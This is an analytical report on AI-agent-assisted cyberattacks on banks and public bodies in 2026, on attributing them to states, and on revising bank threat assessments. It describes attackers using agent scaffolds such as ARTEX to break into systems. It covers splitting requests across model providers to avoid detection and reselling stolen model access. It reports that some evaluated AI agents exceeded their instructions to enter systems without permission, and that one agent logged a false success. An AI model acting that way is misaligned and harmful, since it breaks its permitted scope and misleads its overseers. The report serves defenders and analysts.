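Most of these breaches did not require exceptional skill. The Thai office in the July campaign had a well-known type of website flaw. The Taiwanese equipment maker had left access keys in files on its public website. At the finance ministry, the operator's scripts tried default passwords, and the folders included attack code for a web server that shipped with Windows Server 2003. The operator behind the September campaign worked with eight published flaws, the oldest from 2014. Hunt.io attributes that operator's confirmed breaches to exposed services, unpatched software and stolen credentials.

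The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise says that, in the attacks it has studied, attackers are exploiting only familiar weaknesses, with tools that give a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and says AI makes attackers faster and more persistent while lowering their costs.

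A competent person with ordinary tools could probably have broken into almost any one of these victims' systems. But a flaw from 2014 can stay open for twelve years on a server that nobody bothers to attack, and many small public bodies were probably relying on being ignored without knowing it. If agents make it easy to try every server, leaving old flaws unpatched becomes more dangerous, even though the flaws are the same. The cases fit this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody has shown that these victims would otherwise have been left alone.

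Most of the attacks described here would have been much harder against a council that had fixed its old servers and changed its default passwords, though small councils tend to have the fewest people to do that work. These basic measures would not have stopped everything GTG-20006 did. It got into mailboxes by persuading people to approve a sign-in, and it reached officials through hotel networks that their ministries did not own or maintain.

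## Attacks on banks and payment firms

Attackers who apparently used AI agents took customer records from South Korean banks and other financial firms in the autumn of 2026, even though banks have far more security staff than a district council and regulators inspect their work. In India, attackers got banks and payment providers to make unauthorised payments. No one has shown that a government was behind either case.

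### Why finance is different

A bank loses the money that hackers steal, whereas a ministry still has its staff database after a leak. Hackers can use a payment system to move the money abroad in seconds, before anyone has looked at an alert. Stolen cryptocurrency is even harder to recover because usually no bank can reverse the transfer.

Financial firms also depend on the same suppliers. In 2025 criminals using the Qilin ransomware hit at least 28 organisations, most of them in finance, through a shared IT provider. CybersecAsia reports that the criminals stole more than a million files. Their public messages threatened the stability of South Korea's whole financial sector, according to CFOtech Asia. They didn't need an AI agent to reach so many firms, because breaking into the provider gave them access to its clients.

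Banks also depend on their customers' confidence. They lend out most of what customers deposit, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once, and a customer who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. Losses on bonds started that run, but a cyberattack might also start one if customers doubted that their balances were correct or that they could get their money out.

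### The South Korean attacks

The South Korean breaches came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. However, the operators in Hunt.io's July case had already taken administrators' details from a payment processor.

The Financial Services Commission, the sector's regulator, initially counted seven affected firms, but by 14 October the count had reached 16, with about 100,000 records exposed. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) lists four banks, four savings banks, two credit finance companies, two cryptocurrency businesses and four other firms. The commission suspects that AI agents were used in the attacks and is still investigating whether one group carried out all of them.

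Two of the firms account for most of the damage. Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people and Shinhan Bank one affecting 25,000, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. If these figures are comparable with the commission's total, the 14 firms other than Yegaram and Shinhan lost an average of about 2,500 records each. The number of firms is therefore a better measure of the attackers' reach than of the harm they did.

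The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, South Korea's national ID numbers. Shinhan's records also included customers' annual income and loan limits. A fraudster who knows these details can convincingly pose as a bank employee on the phone, and the commission warned customers about phishing and loan scams.

Regulators have found no evidence that the attackers took account or card numbers, but Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, mentions leaked credit card information at KB Kookmin, as well as some system outages. Both accounts could be right, since the leaked card information may not have included card numbers. The attacks are known to have caused losses of data, but no losses of money are known.

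At one bank, the attacker broke into a service that brokers use to check the progress of loan applications. At another, the target was a system that supports employees working on their phones. Hana's breach came through a sales-support system. Even a bank that guards its main ledger well may run dozens of small services like these, each holding some customer data. An agent can try them all, which a human attacker might not bother to do.

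### The attacker's exposed files

Like several of the operators who attacked governments, this attacker left folders open on the internet. The security company CrowdStrike found them and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Coker explains that CrowdStrike traced all the attacks it examined to one internet address. The server there ran a tool called ARTEX and held Chinese-language instructions for a model on how to carry out security tests. The instructions included the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, where CrowdStrike found the attacker's Claude Code session histories, ARTEX settings and notes the agent had saved.

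ARTEX is a scaffold for automated penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a network with its owner's permission. A Chinese engineer who uses the name Autumn-27 published it for free in July 2026. It does not include a model, so this attacker connected DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services.

In some Claude Code sessions, the attacker used two other models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Grok 4.6 from xAI. Bot Mutiny notes that BleepingComputer's report doesn't make clear which model ran the others. The use of Claude Code is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's own model chose the steps of the attack, as in the July campaign that Hunt.io reported.

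CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that AI had let one person target many organisations very quickly. The number of victims supports his claim about how many were targeted. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, went further, saying that people without specialised skills can now hack with ease. The exposed files are weak evidence for that. In one session, the user asked for help writing a security researcher's CV, which suggests they had some training, unless the CV was exaggerated.

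The attacker seems to have had only a vague plan for making money. CrowdStrike judges with moderate confidence that the attacker wanted money, and the session histories include a request for help finding Telegram groups that sell Korean data. BleepingComputer, describing the same records, reported no specific plan to profit from the data. Both accounts could be true if the attacker stole the data first and looked for a buyer afterwards. An intelligence service is unlikely to need a chatbot's help to find a buyer, but a hacker who works for one and steals for personal profit on the side might.

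### Whether a government was involved

CrowdStrike has not attributed the South Korean attacks to any group it tracks. It thinks the attacker speaks Chinese, based on the language of the prompts and the choice of a Chinese tool, and probably lives in Guangdong province, based on the CV. None of this indicates who employs the attacker. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the user gave conflicting details for the CV, first entering a birth date in 2007 and then an age of 26.

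Police have not decided whether to look for one person or an organised group. By 8 October they had identified 28 internet addresses, most of which were used only to hide the attacker's real location. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking, according to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

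Attackers of financial firms often remain unidentified, so a bank that waits for a firm attribution before acting will usually wait a long time. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports a lawmaker's count of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024, 16 of which still have no known culprit.

A group with a better-supported state link has also used ARTEX. CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that Vapor Panda, which it connects with China, had used ARTEX and DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations, including several foreign ministries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) mentions one operation against 19 American organisations in five sectors, including finance. As with GTG-1002, this is evidence of interest in the financial sector but not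 of a breach.

Counts of Vapor Panda's successes differ widely. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after break-ins at nine organisations, while the headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets. Nine is the safer figure for a threat assessment because CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside those organisations' networks.

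The use of ARTEX in both sets of attacks isn't evidence that Vapor Panda was behind the South Korean ones, since anyone could download the tool for about ten weeks. The developer withdrew it around 8 October and blamed "bad actors" for abusing it. CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's attacks begin on 17 October, so the withdrawal evidently came too late to stop them. On 13 November the FBI warned that copies and a paid edition were still in use. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor. Whoever planted it could take control of the computers running that copy, so data stolen with it might reach a second thief unknown to both the bank and the first thief.

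### Unauthorised payments in India

In mid-November 2026, CERT-In, India's cyber response agency, warned that AI-assisted attackers had caused unauthorised payments at banks and other financial firms, and had also hit technology companies that support government-linked payments or pay suppliers for clients. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes in general terms how the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements, then let the ordinary payment process run.

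Suppose a firm pays 500 suppliers every Friday. If someone changes one supplier's bank details on Thursday, the payment software will work as designed and send that supplier's money to the wrong account. An alarm for break-ins to the payment software would not go off. The firm has to notice the changed record, perhaps by having a second person confirm new bank details with the supplier. CERT-In found weaknesses in this kind of independent checking.

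CERT-In did not attribute the payments to anyone, so no state link is known. It also did not say how much was lost or what the AI contributed to the fraud. An agent could plausibly help an outsider work out how an unfamiliar company approves its payments, which would otherwise take days of reading, but a dishonest employee could make the same change without AI.

In an earlier advisory about a financially motivated campaign, CERT-In said agents had cut the time between the first break-in and the final harm from days to a few hours. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a government body, described unauthorised transfers worth several crore rupees (one crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000) through the systems firms use to pay out funds. CERT-In has also named a group, Crafty Falcon, that it believes used ARTEX and similar tools against financial firms. It's unclear how far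 these warnings concern the same attacks, so it would be a mistake to add up their victims or attribute the November payments to Crafty Falcon.

CERT-In disclosed that some AI agents being researched and evaluated had exceeded their instructions and entered Indian systems without permission. So an investigator who finds an AI agent in a bank's network can't assume that a thief or a foreign government sent it.

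The Indian cases are more worrying than the South Korean ones in one respect, because attackers stole money. They also affected the records a firm uses to determine whom it owes. After this kind of fraud, a bank has to check which entries are genuine before it can safely resume payments, which it would not have to do after a data leak.

### North Korea

North Korea has the clearest reason of any state to rob banks, because sanctions have left it short of money. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT38* entry describes a North Korean state group that has targeted banks, casinos, cryptocurrency exchanges and cash machines in at least 38 countries since 2014. The group's operations include the theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

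Most of the stolen money now comes from cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike (2026) says that hackers linked to North Korea stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025, and InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike flags AI-driven cyberattacks on global financial firms* (2026) gives the reported total as $2.02 billion. About $1.5 billion of that probably came from the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. It took place three days before Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code. North Korea's biggest theft therefore did not depend on the current generation of coding agents, and the yearly total is a bad measure of how much AI has added to these thefts.

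North Korea also had specialised teams before it had AI coding agents. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* describes two units that concentrate on cryptocurrency and a third that spies on industrial, logistics and defence companies. All three share tools and servers. Agents would probably help such teams work faster and try more targets, but the teams already have the skills that agents might give a beginner.

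#### Decoy documents

Decoy documents provide the most direct sign that North Korean hackers use coding agents. The South Korean security company Genians analysed 13 malicious files emailed in August 2026 by Kimsuky, a North Korean group known mostly for espionage. The documents were disguised as insurance bills and notices about government funds. Some of the PDFs listed "opencode", an open-source coding agent, as the program that had created them. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Genians considered this its first sign of Kimsuky using coding agents in attacks.

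Genians found the documents so similar in structure and wording that it thinks Kimsuky mass-produced them from one prompt or template. The method of delivering the malware had changed little. In other work, Genians found signs that Kimsuky had tried the coding tool Cursor and AI models running on its own computers. It also saw decoys about finance and cryptocurrency that it believes AI wrote. The possible use of local models matters more to defenders, because no AI company can monitor them or shut them off.

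This evidence concerns how attackers prepare and deceive their targets. Genians found the agent's name in the bait, not in a record of an agent moving through a bank's systems or transferring funds. OpenAI likewise found Korean-speaking accounts whose activity overlapped with known phishing against diplomatic missions in South Korea. It considered the activity consistent with North Korean hackers but could not itself confirm the attribution.

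#### Remote workers

North Koreans also get into companies by applying for remote programming jobs. They pose as people from other countries and send their pay home. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described workers who used Claude to build false identities, pass coding tests and do the work at large American technology companies. According to Anthropic, some of them could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English.

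This evidence supports the novice effect better than anything in the intrusion cases, although it concerns holding down a programming job rather than breaking into a network. A government that once had to train a programmer for years can now have someone with much less training apply for these jobs and use an AI coding agent to do the work.

A fraudulent employee is in some ways worse for a bank than a hacker. The bank itself supplies the laptop, the password and permission to use its systems, so there is no initial break-in to detect. The worker may just draw a salary for years, or may steal. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged four North Koreans who allegedly took jobs at cryptocurrency companies and stole more than $900,000 from them. An AI tool that helps a worker pass the interview may therefore contribute to a theft even if it is not used in the intrusion.

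CrowdStrike also reports that intrusions in which a person typed the commands rose by 43 percent at financial firms worldwide over two years. Banks still face many attackers who work by hand, though the figure covers all attackers, not only state-linked ones.

### What supervisors did

South Korea's regulators responded first with inspections. By 8 October they had checked 555 financial firms in 12 areas of security and found deficiencies at 130 of them (23.4 percent). Park lists missing updates, poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer support, a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, and weak login and permission checks on external systems. Much the same weaknesses let attackers into small public bodies. The true share of firms with deficiencies may well be higher, since inspectors working at that speed could hardly examine every broker portal.

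The commission told firms to examine all systems reachable from outside, and it plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, admitted to parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Parliament's policy committee summoned the heads of the five largest banks.

A riskier proposal would relax South Korean rules that require financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from outside ones. The commission is considering this so that banks can use external AI services to find weaknesses. Lee told parliament that defenders have no choice but to use AI against AI. He may be right, but each new connection to an outside service also gives attackers a possible way in, and the systems they broke into this autumn included several built to serve people outside the bank's main offices. An exception for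 tools that can inspect a system without changing it would be easier to justify than a general relaxation.

In India, CERT-In's advice focuses on records and approvals. The agency asks organisations to review the security of business applications, user identities and third-party connections, and to monitor for misuse of trusted processes as well as break-ins. This is probably more useful against payment fraud like November's than another malware scanner.

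Rules that predate the attacks already deal to some extent with shared suppliers, whose failures no single bank can prevent. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, puts technology providers that are critical to finance under direct oversight. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, named cyber risk and reliance on a few suppliers among the ways AI could threaten financial stability.

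### One bank or all of them

The financial system is in danger when many firms fail together, or when one failure makes customers and other banks stop trusting the rest. A series of breaches at separate firms can be costly without endangering the system.

Suppose twenty banks each have a one-in-twenty chance of a serious breach this year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that five or more banks suffer one is about one in 400. But if all twenty use the same product, and attackers have a one-in-twenty chance of finding a flaw in it and exploiting that flaw at all of them before anyone fixes it, the chance that all twenty suffer a breach together is one in twenty. The expected number of breaches is one in both cases, and a bank that assesses only its own risk would see no difference between them.

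Agents could make the second situation more likely, because they can try the same flaw on many firms at once. The autumn's cases show signs of this. The FBI's alert on ARTEX describes a break-in at a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT companies, after which attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Those were attempts, and the alert isn't specifically about banks, but the break-in at one supplier gave the attackers many further targets.

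*CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* (Smith, 2026) describes a criminal group that used AI agents to target more than 400 banks, payment providers and other financial firms in Latin America. One agent set the objective, three others proposed approaches and another chose between them. Straiker, the security company that found the system, linked it to more than 270 AI-written attack reports on real organisations. Straiker has not said how many firms the group breached or how much money the firms lost.

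The South Korean attacks offer a rough test of whether depositors would keep confidence in their banks after an attack. In *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026), Park reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by 3 percent, or 20 trillion won ($15 billion), from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. Fixed-term deposits fell by only about 0.3 percent. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw eight times the 3 percent share in a single day.

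Even the 3 percent fall in demand deposits may have little to do with hacking. These deposits rise and fall with paydays, tax bills and the stock market, and the figures are not compared with those for an ordinary October. Two of the five banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, are not on the commission's list of affected firms. A breakdown by bank would help but could be hard to interpret, because if Woori and NongHyup lost as much as the others, either the breaches had no effect or fear had spread to the whole sector.

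On this evidence, agents threaten many individual firms at about the same time, but nothing public shows that they have endangered a financial system. The South Korean breaches came through peripheral systems at separate firms, and the payments in India caused no reported bank run or wider stoppage. The most serious change would be an attack that combined the two by falsifying payment records at a supplier that many banks share.

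Motive also limits the danger for now, because thieves, including North Korea, need working banks and exchanges to use the money they steal. A government that wanted to cause disruption during a war would not have that reason to hold back, and could use the same access to stop payments rather than steal money.

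## Telling state-linked operators from others

South Korean police still don't know whether one person or an organised group attacked the country's banks, let alone whether a government was involved. Even a confirmed government link could mean that the hackers are government employees, that they sell their services to a ministry, or that they live in a country whose police leave them alone.

### Degrees of state link

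The hackers most closely linked to a state are employed by one of its services, which pays them and assigns their targets. Forest Blizzard, for example, is a group that Microsoft ties to Russian military intelligence. Contractors work for a government under an agreement and may have other customers. Tolerated freelancers have no agreement, but officials know roughly what they do and let them continue, perhaps because the victims are abroad or because the officials buy some of the stolen data.

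In many cases, investigators know only an operator's language and targets, which aren't enough to establish a relationship with a government. The operator could be an employee, a contractor, a freelancer or a thief with no ties to any government.

Each type of link between hackers and a state requires different evidence. A contract or payment can show that a company works for a ministry. Toleration is the hardest to prove because investigators have to show that officials knew about the hacking and chose not to act. A lack of arrests is not enough, since police everywhere fail to catch hackers they want to arrest.

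### Integrity Technology Group

China's Ministry of State Security hired Integrity Technology Group, a cybersecurity company in Beijing, to assist in attacks on universities, government agencies, telecoms providers and media organisations, according to Greig (2026) in *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon*. On 8 October 2026, agencies from seven countries published a joint advisory about the company, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, 2026).

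The advisory's summary describes scanning tools, botnets (networks of hijacked devices) and hands-on work, but does not mention AI agents. The hackers have used one of the scanners, which has more than 1,300 scripts, since at least 2017. So a contractor could give a government wide reach long before coding agents existed.

The case also shows how contractors complicate attribution. The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026) notes that the agencies use a single label for the company and the hackers it equips, and do not specify who carried out each break-in. The hackers ran a web application that let third parties read stolen email, and the agencies do not name those readers. One organisation may therefore have built the tools, while another broke in and a third read the email. An investigator who recognises the scanner can tell who supplied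 it, but not necessarily who used it.

The evidence for the state link is unusually varied. The agencies drew on material the FBI had recovered in several investigations. Greig reports that in some cases the stolen data could be opened only from internet addresses in the Chinese city of Xiamen, which suggests the readers were there but doesn't show who employed them. In 2024 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the company's chairman had publicly admitted to years of gathering intelligence for Chinese government security agencies. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions on the company, which told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that the American accusations had no factual basis.

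The agencies warn, however, that these hackers may also do work unrelated to the company. They also say that security companies' names for the activity, such as Flax Typhoon and RedJuliett, may not match the US government's groupings one-to-one.

### Account records, network traces and exposed servers

A company that runs a model can often read an operator's requests from the first plan to the sorting of stolen files, so its account records show the operator's intentions more directly than other evidence does. Anthropic was able to report that one of the students in GTG-10007 was interviewing for an offensive hacking job, which a victim's logs would probably not show. But the name on an account may be false, and the company cannot see what the operator does without the model. Anthropic says it can no longer see influence operations, such as fake news sites, once they go live. It can follow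 an intrusion further if the agent runs commands on the victim's network.

Account records also cover only one company's users, and they probably miss more of the careful groups than the careless ones.

Traces on a victim's network can show what intruders did, when they did it and often what they took. An investigator with records from many victims can also match an intrusion with earlier ones, as Microsoft did with the hotel campaign. The traces rarely show who employs the intruder. Agents probably make them less revealing of the operator's working hours and favourite commands, because an agent can work all night and its choice of commands comes from its model. The operator may still approve the agent's work during office hours, but only the model's provider is likely to see those approvals.

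Microsoft found that the most reliable sign of ARTEX, the free attack tool used against the South Korean banks, is that it sends many different requests in a short time and quickly retries variations (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft*). This helps defenders recognise the tool but not identify who is using it, because Chinese and North Korean state groups and criminals all use it.

Known network traces also come only from detected attacks, and ARTEX does nothing by default to hide its activity. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, says attackers who move so fast give up stealth and depth (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). A group that slowed its agents down might not appear in any figures.

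Servers that attackers leave exposed can hold session logs, target lists and notes that nobody selected for publication, but these records can still be misleading. The user of the South Korean attacker's server gave conflicting ages for a CV, and the agents in Hunt.io's September case recorded a success that never happened. An operator could also plant false clues, though that seems unlikely for several known servers because their contents are embarrassing.

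Exposed servers mostly reveal careless operators. Suppose 50 state groups and 50 criminal groups use agents, but only one of the state groups and ten of the criminal groups leave a server open. Researchers who found only those groups might wrongly conclude that governments hardly use agents. An exposed server also doesn't prove that an attack took place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found more than 1,400 exposed ARTEX installations, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate security testers.

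Agreement between these sources is stronger evidence than a second report of the same kind, because their biases differ. A provider's records and a victim's logs, for example, are unlikely to contain the same mistake. But all three kinds of source provide little evidence about who pays the operator, so adding more of them may establish what happened but not whether the operator is a contractor or a freelancer.

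### When the account belongs to someone else

Resold access puts another business between the provider and the attacker. If a reseller passes on requests from many customers through one account, the provider sees their work mixed together and may know only the reseller's name. Banning the account could stop an attack without revealing who was behind it.

Anthropic describes a group, GTG-50021, that speaks Russian and Ukrainian and sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude. The group actually sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer could therefore mistakenly tell an investigator that they had used Claude, while someone else was using their real Claude account.

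Stolen access keys have a similar effect. In one ShinyHunters case, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks in further attacks, including one on a French retail chain. The provider's records would at first have pointed to the victim, and the attacker's requests would have been mixed with the victim's normal work. A sudden change in a company's requests can reveal the theft, however, and Anthropic did identify several operators who used stolen keys.

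Attackers can also divide their work between models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used DeepSeek along with another commercial model. If one provider sees only requests to summarise documents and the other sees only requests to test software, neither may have enough evidence to recognise an intrusion. If both recognise it, they may report it under different names, and a threat assessment could then count one campaign twice.

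### Anthropic's claim about sophistication

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, and argued that the main difference between state-sponsored groups and criminals is now intent. Its best evidence is that a hacktivist, a criminal crew and the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 all used agents to run campaigns against many victims. These campaigns involved custom tools and more data than a person could process by hand. The hacktivist, GTG-50029, worked alone and broke into at least 14 of 42 tracked organisations.

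Analysts call several different things sophisticated, including custom tools, scale and carefulness, and it helps to judge them separately. Agents have clearly made it easier to build custom tools and to work on many victims at once, but they don't seem to have made operators equally careful. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate automated a search of 1.8 million Android apps for login secrets, yet exposed the address of their own server. An analyst who saw only the search might have assumed a well-funded team was behind it. Carefulness isn't a reliable way to identify state-linked operators either, because government hackers also make mistakes.

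A selection of notable cases can't show how much weaker sophistication has become as a sign of state backing, because it doesn't show how often an ordinary criminal's work now looks like a state's. Intent isn't a simple replacement for sophistication either, because investigators have to infer it from what the attacker does.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how a clue can lose most of its value and still be useful. Suppose states carry out 20 of every 100 intrusions, and analysts see sophisticated work in 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. That makes 12 sophisticated intrusions by states and 4 by others. Finding sophisticated work therefore raises the probability that a state is responsible from 20 percent to 75 percent (12 of 16).

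Now suppose that agents raise those rates to 70 percent for states and 35 percent for others. States would then carry out 14 sophisticated intrusions and everyone else 28, so seeing sophistication would raise the probability of a state attacker only to 14 in 42, or 33 percent. Sophistication would be a weaker clue than before, even though more state attacks would show it, because its strength depends on the ratio between the two rates, which would have fallen from 12 to 2.

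On these numbers, Anthropic is right to call sophistication unreliable, since an analyst who blamed a state for every sophisticated intrusion would be wrong two times out of three. Sophistication is still some evidence of a state, because states are behind 33 percent of sophisticated intrusions and 20 percent of all intrusions. Unsophisticated intrusions are about as likely to come from states as before. States were behind 8 of 84 at the old rates and are behind 6 of 58 at the new ones, or roughly 10 percent both times.

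The probability that a state is behind an intrusion also depends on the share of all intrusions that states carry out. If agents attract so many new criminals that states account for only 10 in 100 intrusions, sophisticated work raises the probability of a state operator to just 18 percent. Analysts should also use different starting figures for different victims, since a defence ministry has more reason than a bicycle maker to suspect a foreign government.

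### What still separates states from others

Other clues can make up for some of this loss. Suppose the choice of targets fits a government's intelligence needs in 60 percent of state intrusions and 10 percent of the others. Among the 42 sophisticated intrusions, about 8 by states and 3 by others would then fit, which brings the probability that a state is responsible back to 75 percent. This calculation optimistically assumes that, within each group, sophisticated attackers choose the same kinds of targets as everyone else. A capable hacktivist may well target a ministry.

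Agents also make target lists harder to interpret. GTG-10007's automated workflows examined foreign governments' systems, but Anthropic reports that the group's operators worked by hand only on Chinese victims. The victims that operators work on by hand are probably a better guide to whether a group is state-linked than a target list compiled by software.

How an attacker uses stolen data can be more revealing. GTG-20006, whose targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, spent days studying a stolen drone vision system. It also copied victims' WhatsApp conversations in bulk while preventing read receipts that might have alerted them. A thief after money would have little reason to do either. By contrast, GTG-50029 chose political targets that might have interested a foreign intelligence service, but then published a service that let people look up supporters of a political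 movement by name. Publication doesn't rule out a state, though, since Russian military intelligence released stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016 through a hacktivist persona it had invented.

Patience is a useful clue to state backing because somebody has to pay hackers who steal nothing they can sell. Greig reports that Chris Butera, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says Chinese government hackers get into critical infrastructure so they can disrupt it later, at a time they choose. Few criminals could afford to wait like that. But agents can renew stolen access on a schedule, as GTG-20006's did, so waiting is taking less effort, and patience may lose some of its value as evidence, much as sophistication has.

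Infrastructure, meaning the servers, web domains and hijacked devices behind an attack, helps connect one intrusion with another, but it is less useful for identifying the attackers' employer if a contractor supplies several groups. Public tools are even less useful for this. Microsoft lists Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, both Chinese state groups, among the users of ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing tool. In *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, Arghire (2026) adds Storm-0940, another China-linked group, which targeted hundreds of organisations.

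Human sources, such as informants, defectors and people who leak contracts, are often the only way to tell an employee from a contractor or a freelancer. These sources can be wrong or have their own motives. Governments rarely publish what they learn from them, so a bank usually has to decide how far to trust a government's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

### The known cases on this scale

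The table shows the closest government link that the public evidence supports for each case. "Degree unknown" means some evidence supports a government link, but not enough to tell employees from contractors or freelancers.

| Case | Closest supported link | Basis | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | State service | Microsoft ties the hotel campaign to a group that the US and UK attribute to Russia's SVR | The attribution of the 2026 campaign rests on companies' judgement |
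| GTG-1002 | State service or contractor | Anthropic's high confidence, overlaps with earlier groups | Most of the evidence is private |
| Vapor Panda | Degree unknown | CrowdStrike connects the group with China | That connection does not identify an employer |
| CIA and FBI breaches | Degree unknown | US officials' judgement | The officials are unnamed, and no agency has confirmed it |
| GTG-10007 | Possibly a freelancer or contractor | Collection suited state priorities, one student had ties to security companies | No known sponsor, hands-on work only against Chinese victims |
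| July campaign | Language and targets only | Chinese notes, foreign government targets | Payment firms were targets too |
| September campaign | Language and targets only | Chinese-speaking operator, some political targets | Chinese public bodies were among the victims |
| Thai finance ministry | Target only | The ministry would interest a foreign government | Even the operator's language is uncertain |
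| South Korean banks | Language only | Chinese prompts and tools | The attacker apparently wanted money |

GTG-10007 is the hardest of these to classify. Governments that tolerate hackers usually expect them not to attack domestic targets, so the attacks on Chinese companies are evidence against state tolerance. The attacks don't rule out contract work, since the same people may hack both for a government and for themselves. The student who was looking for a job could also become a contractor without changing tools or targets.

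Press reports sometimes make a link sound firmer than the original source did. Anthropic describes GTG-20006's methods and targets as "consistent with" Russian state espionage, but The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) calls the group "state-sponsored". Microsoft's evidence supports that stronger wording. The article also describes GTG-10007's collection as aligned with Beijing's priorities, although Anthropic wrote only of "state intelligence priorities" and nobody has published evidence that GTG-10007 has a sponsor.

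In the most prominent recent case, US officials told The New York Times in early December 2026 that hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX to get into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Constantin reports that the Times also received research from SpyCloud, a security company, based on a server the hackers appeared to rent. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) notes that the officials were "more confident" than before, but that none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. A Chinese embassy spokesman said Beijing opposes using cybersecurity issues to smear China. Outsiders can check much less here than in the case of Integrity Technology Group, on which the agencies published 58 pages, including technical indicators.

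The CIA's name on the list of victims is also weaker evidence of a state link than it seems. The affected system was an unclassified system for analysing open sources, and IANS reports that it was unclear whether the activity went beyond opportunistic probing. ARTEX typically tries known, unpatched flaws on whatever targets its operator gives it. If the operator gave it a long list of vulnerable systems, the hackers may not have been looking for the CIA.

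## How a threat assessment should change

A bank that can't tell whether a government is behind an attack can still estimate how many attacks to expect and how many will succeed. The simplest method multiplies three terms:

expected breaches a year = capable actors × serious attempts per actor × chance that each attempt succeeds

A capable actor is a person or group that could break into this bank and reach something of value. A serious attempt is one in which the actor tries to break in, rather than only scanning, and would continue if that worked.

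Suppose a bank faces 10 capable actors, each makes 4 serious attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. The bank would then have 0.8 breaches a year on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach in the year is about 55 percent.

If the number of actors and the attempts per actor both triple, the bank faces 360 attempts instead of 40 and should expect 7.2 breaches. To get back to 0.8 breaches, it would have to cut the attackers' success rate to about 0.22 percent, a ninth of what it was.

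This assumes that the 20 new actors are as good as the original 10, which is unlikely if they can attack banks only because they have an agent. It is better to estimate each group separately and add up the results. These numbers are also illustrative:

| Group | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established actors, before agents | 10 | 4 | 2% | 0.8 |
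| Established actors, with agents | 10 | 12 | 2% | 2.4 |
| New actors, with agents | 20 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.48 |

With agents, the total is 2.88, or 3.6 times the starting figure rather than nine times. Most of the increase comes from extra attempts by actors who could already get in.

The bank has to estimate the harm from each breach separately, and the formula also omits the risk that one shared flaw could affect many banks at once.

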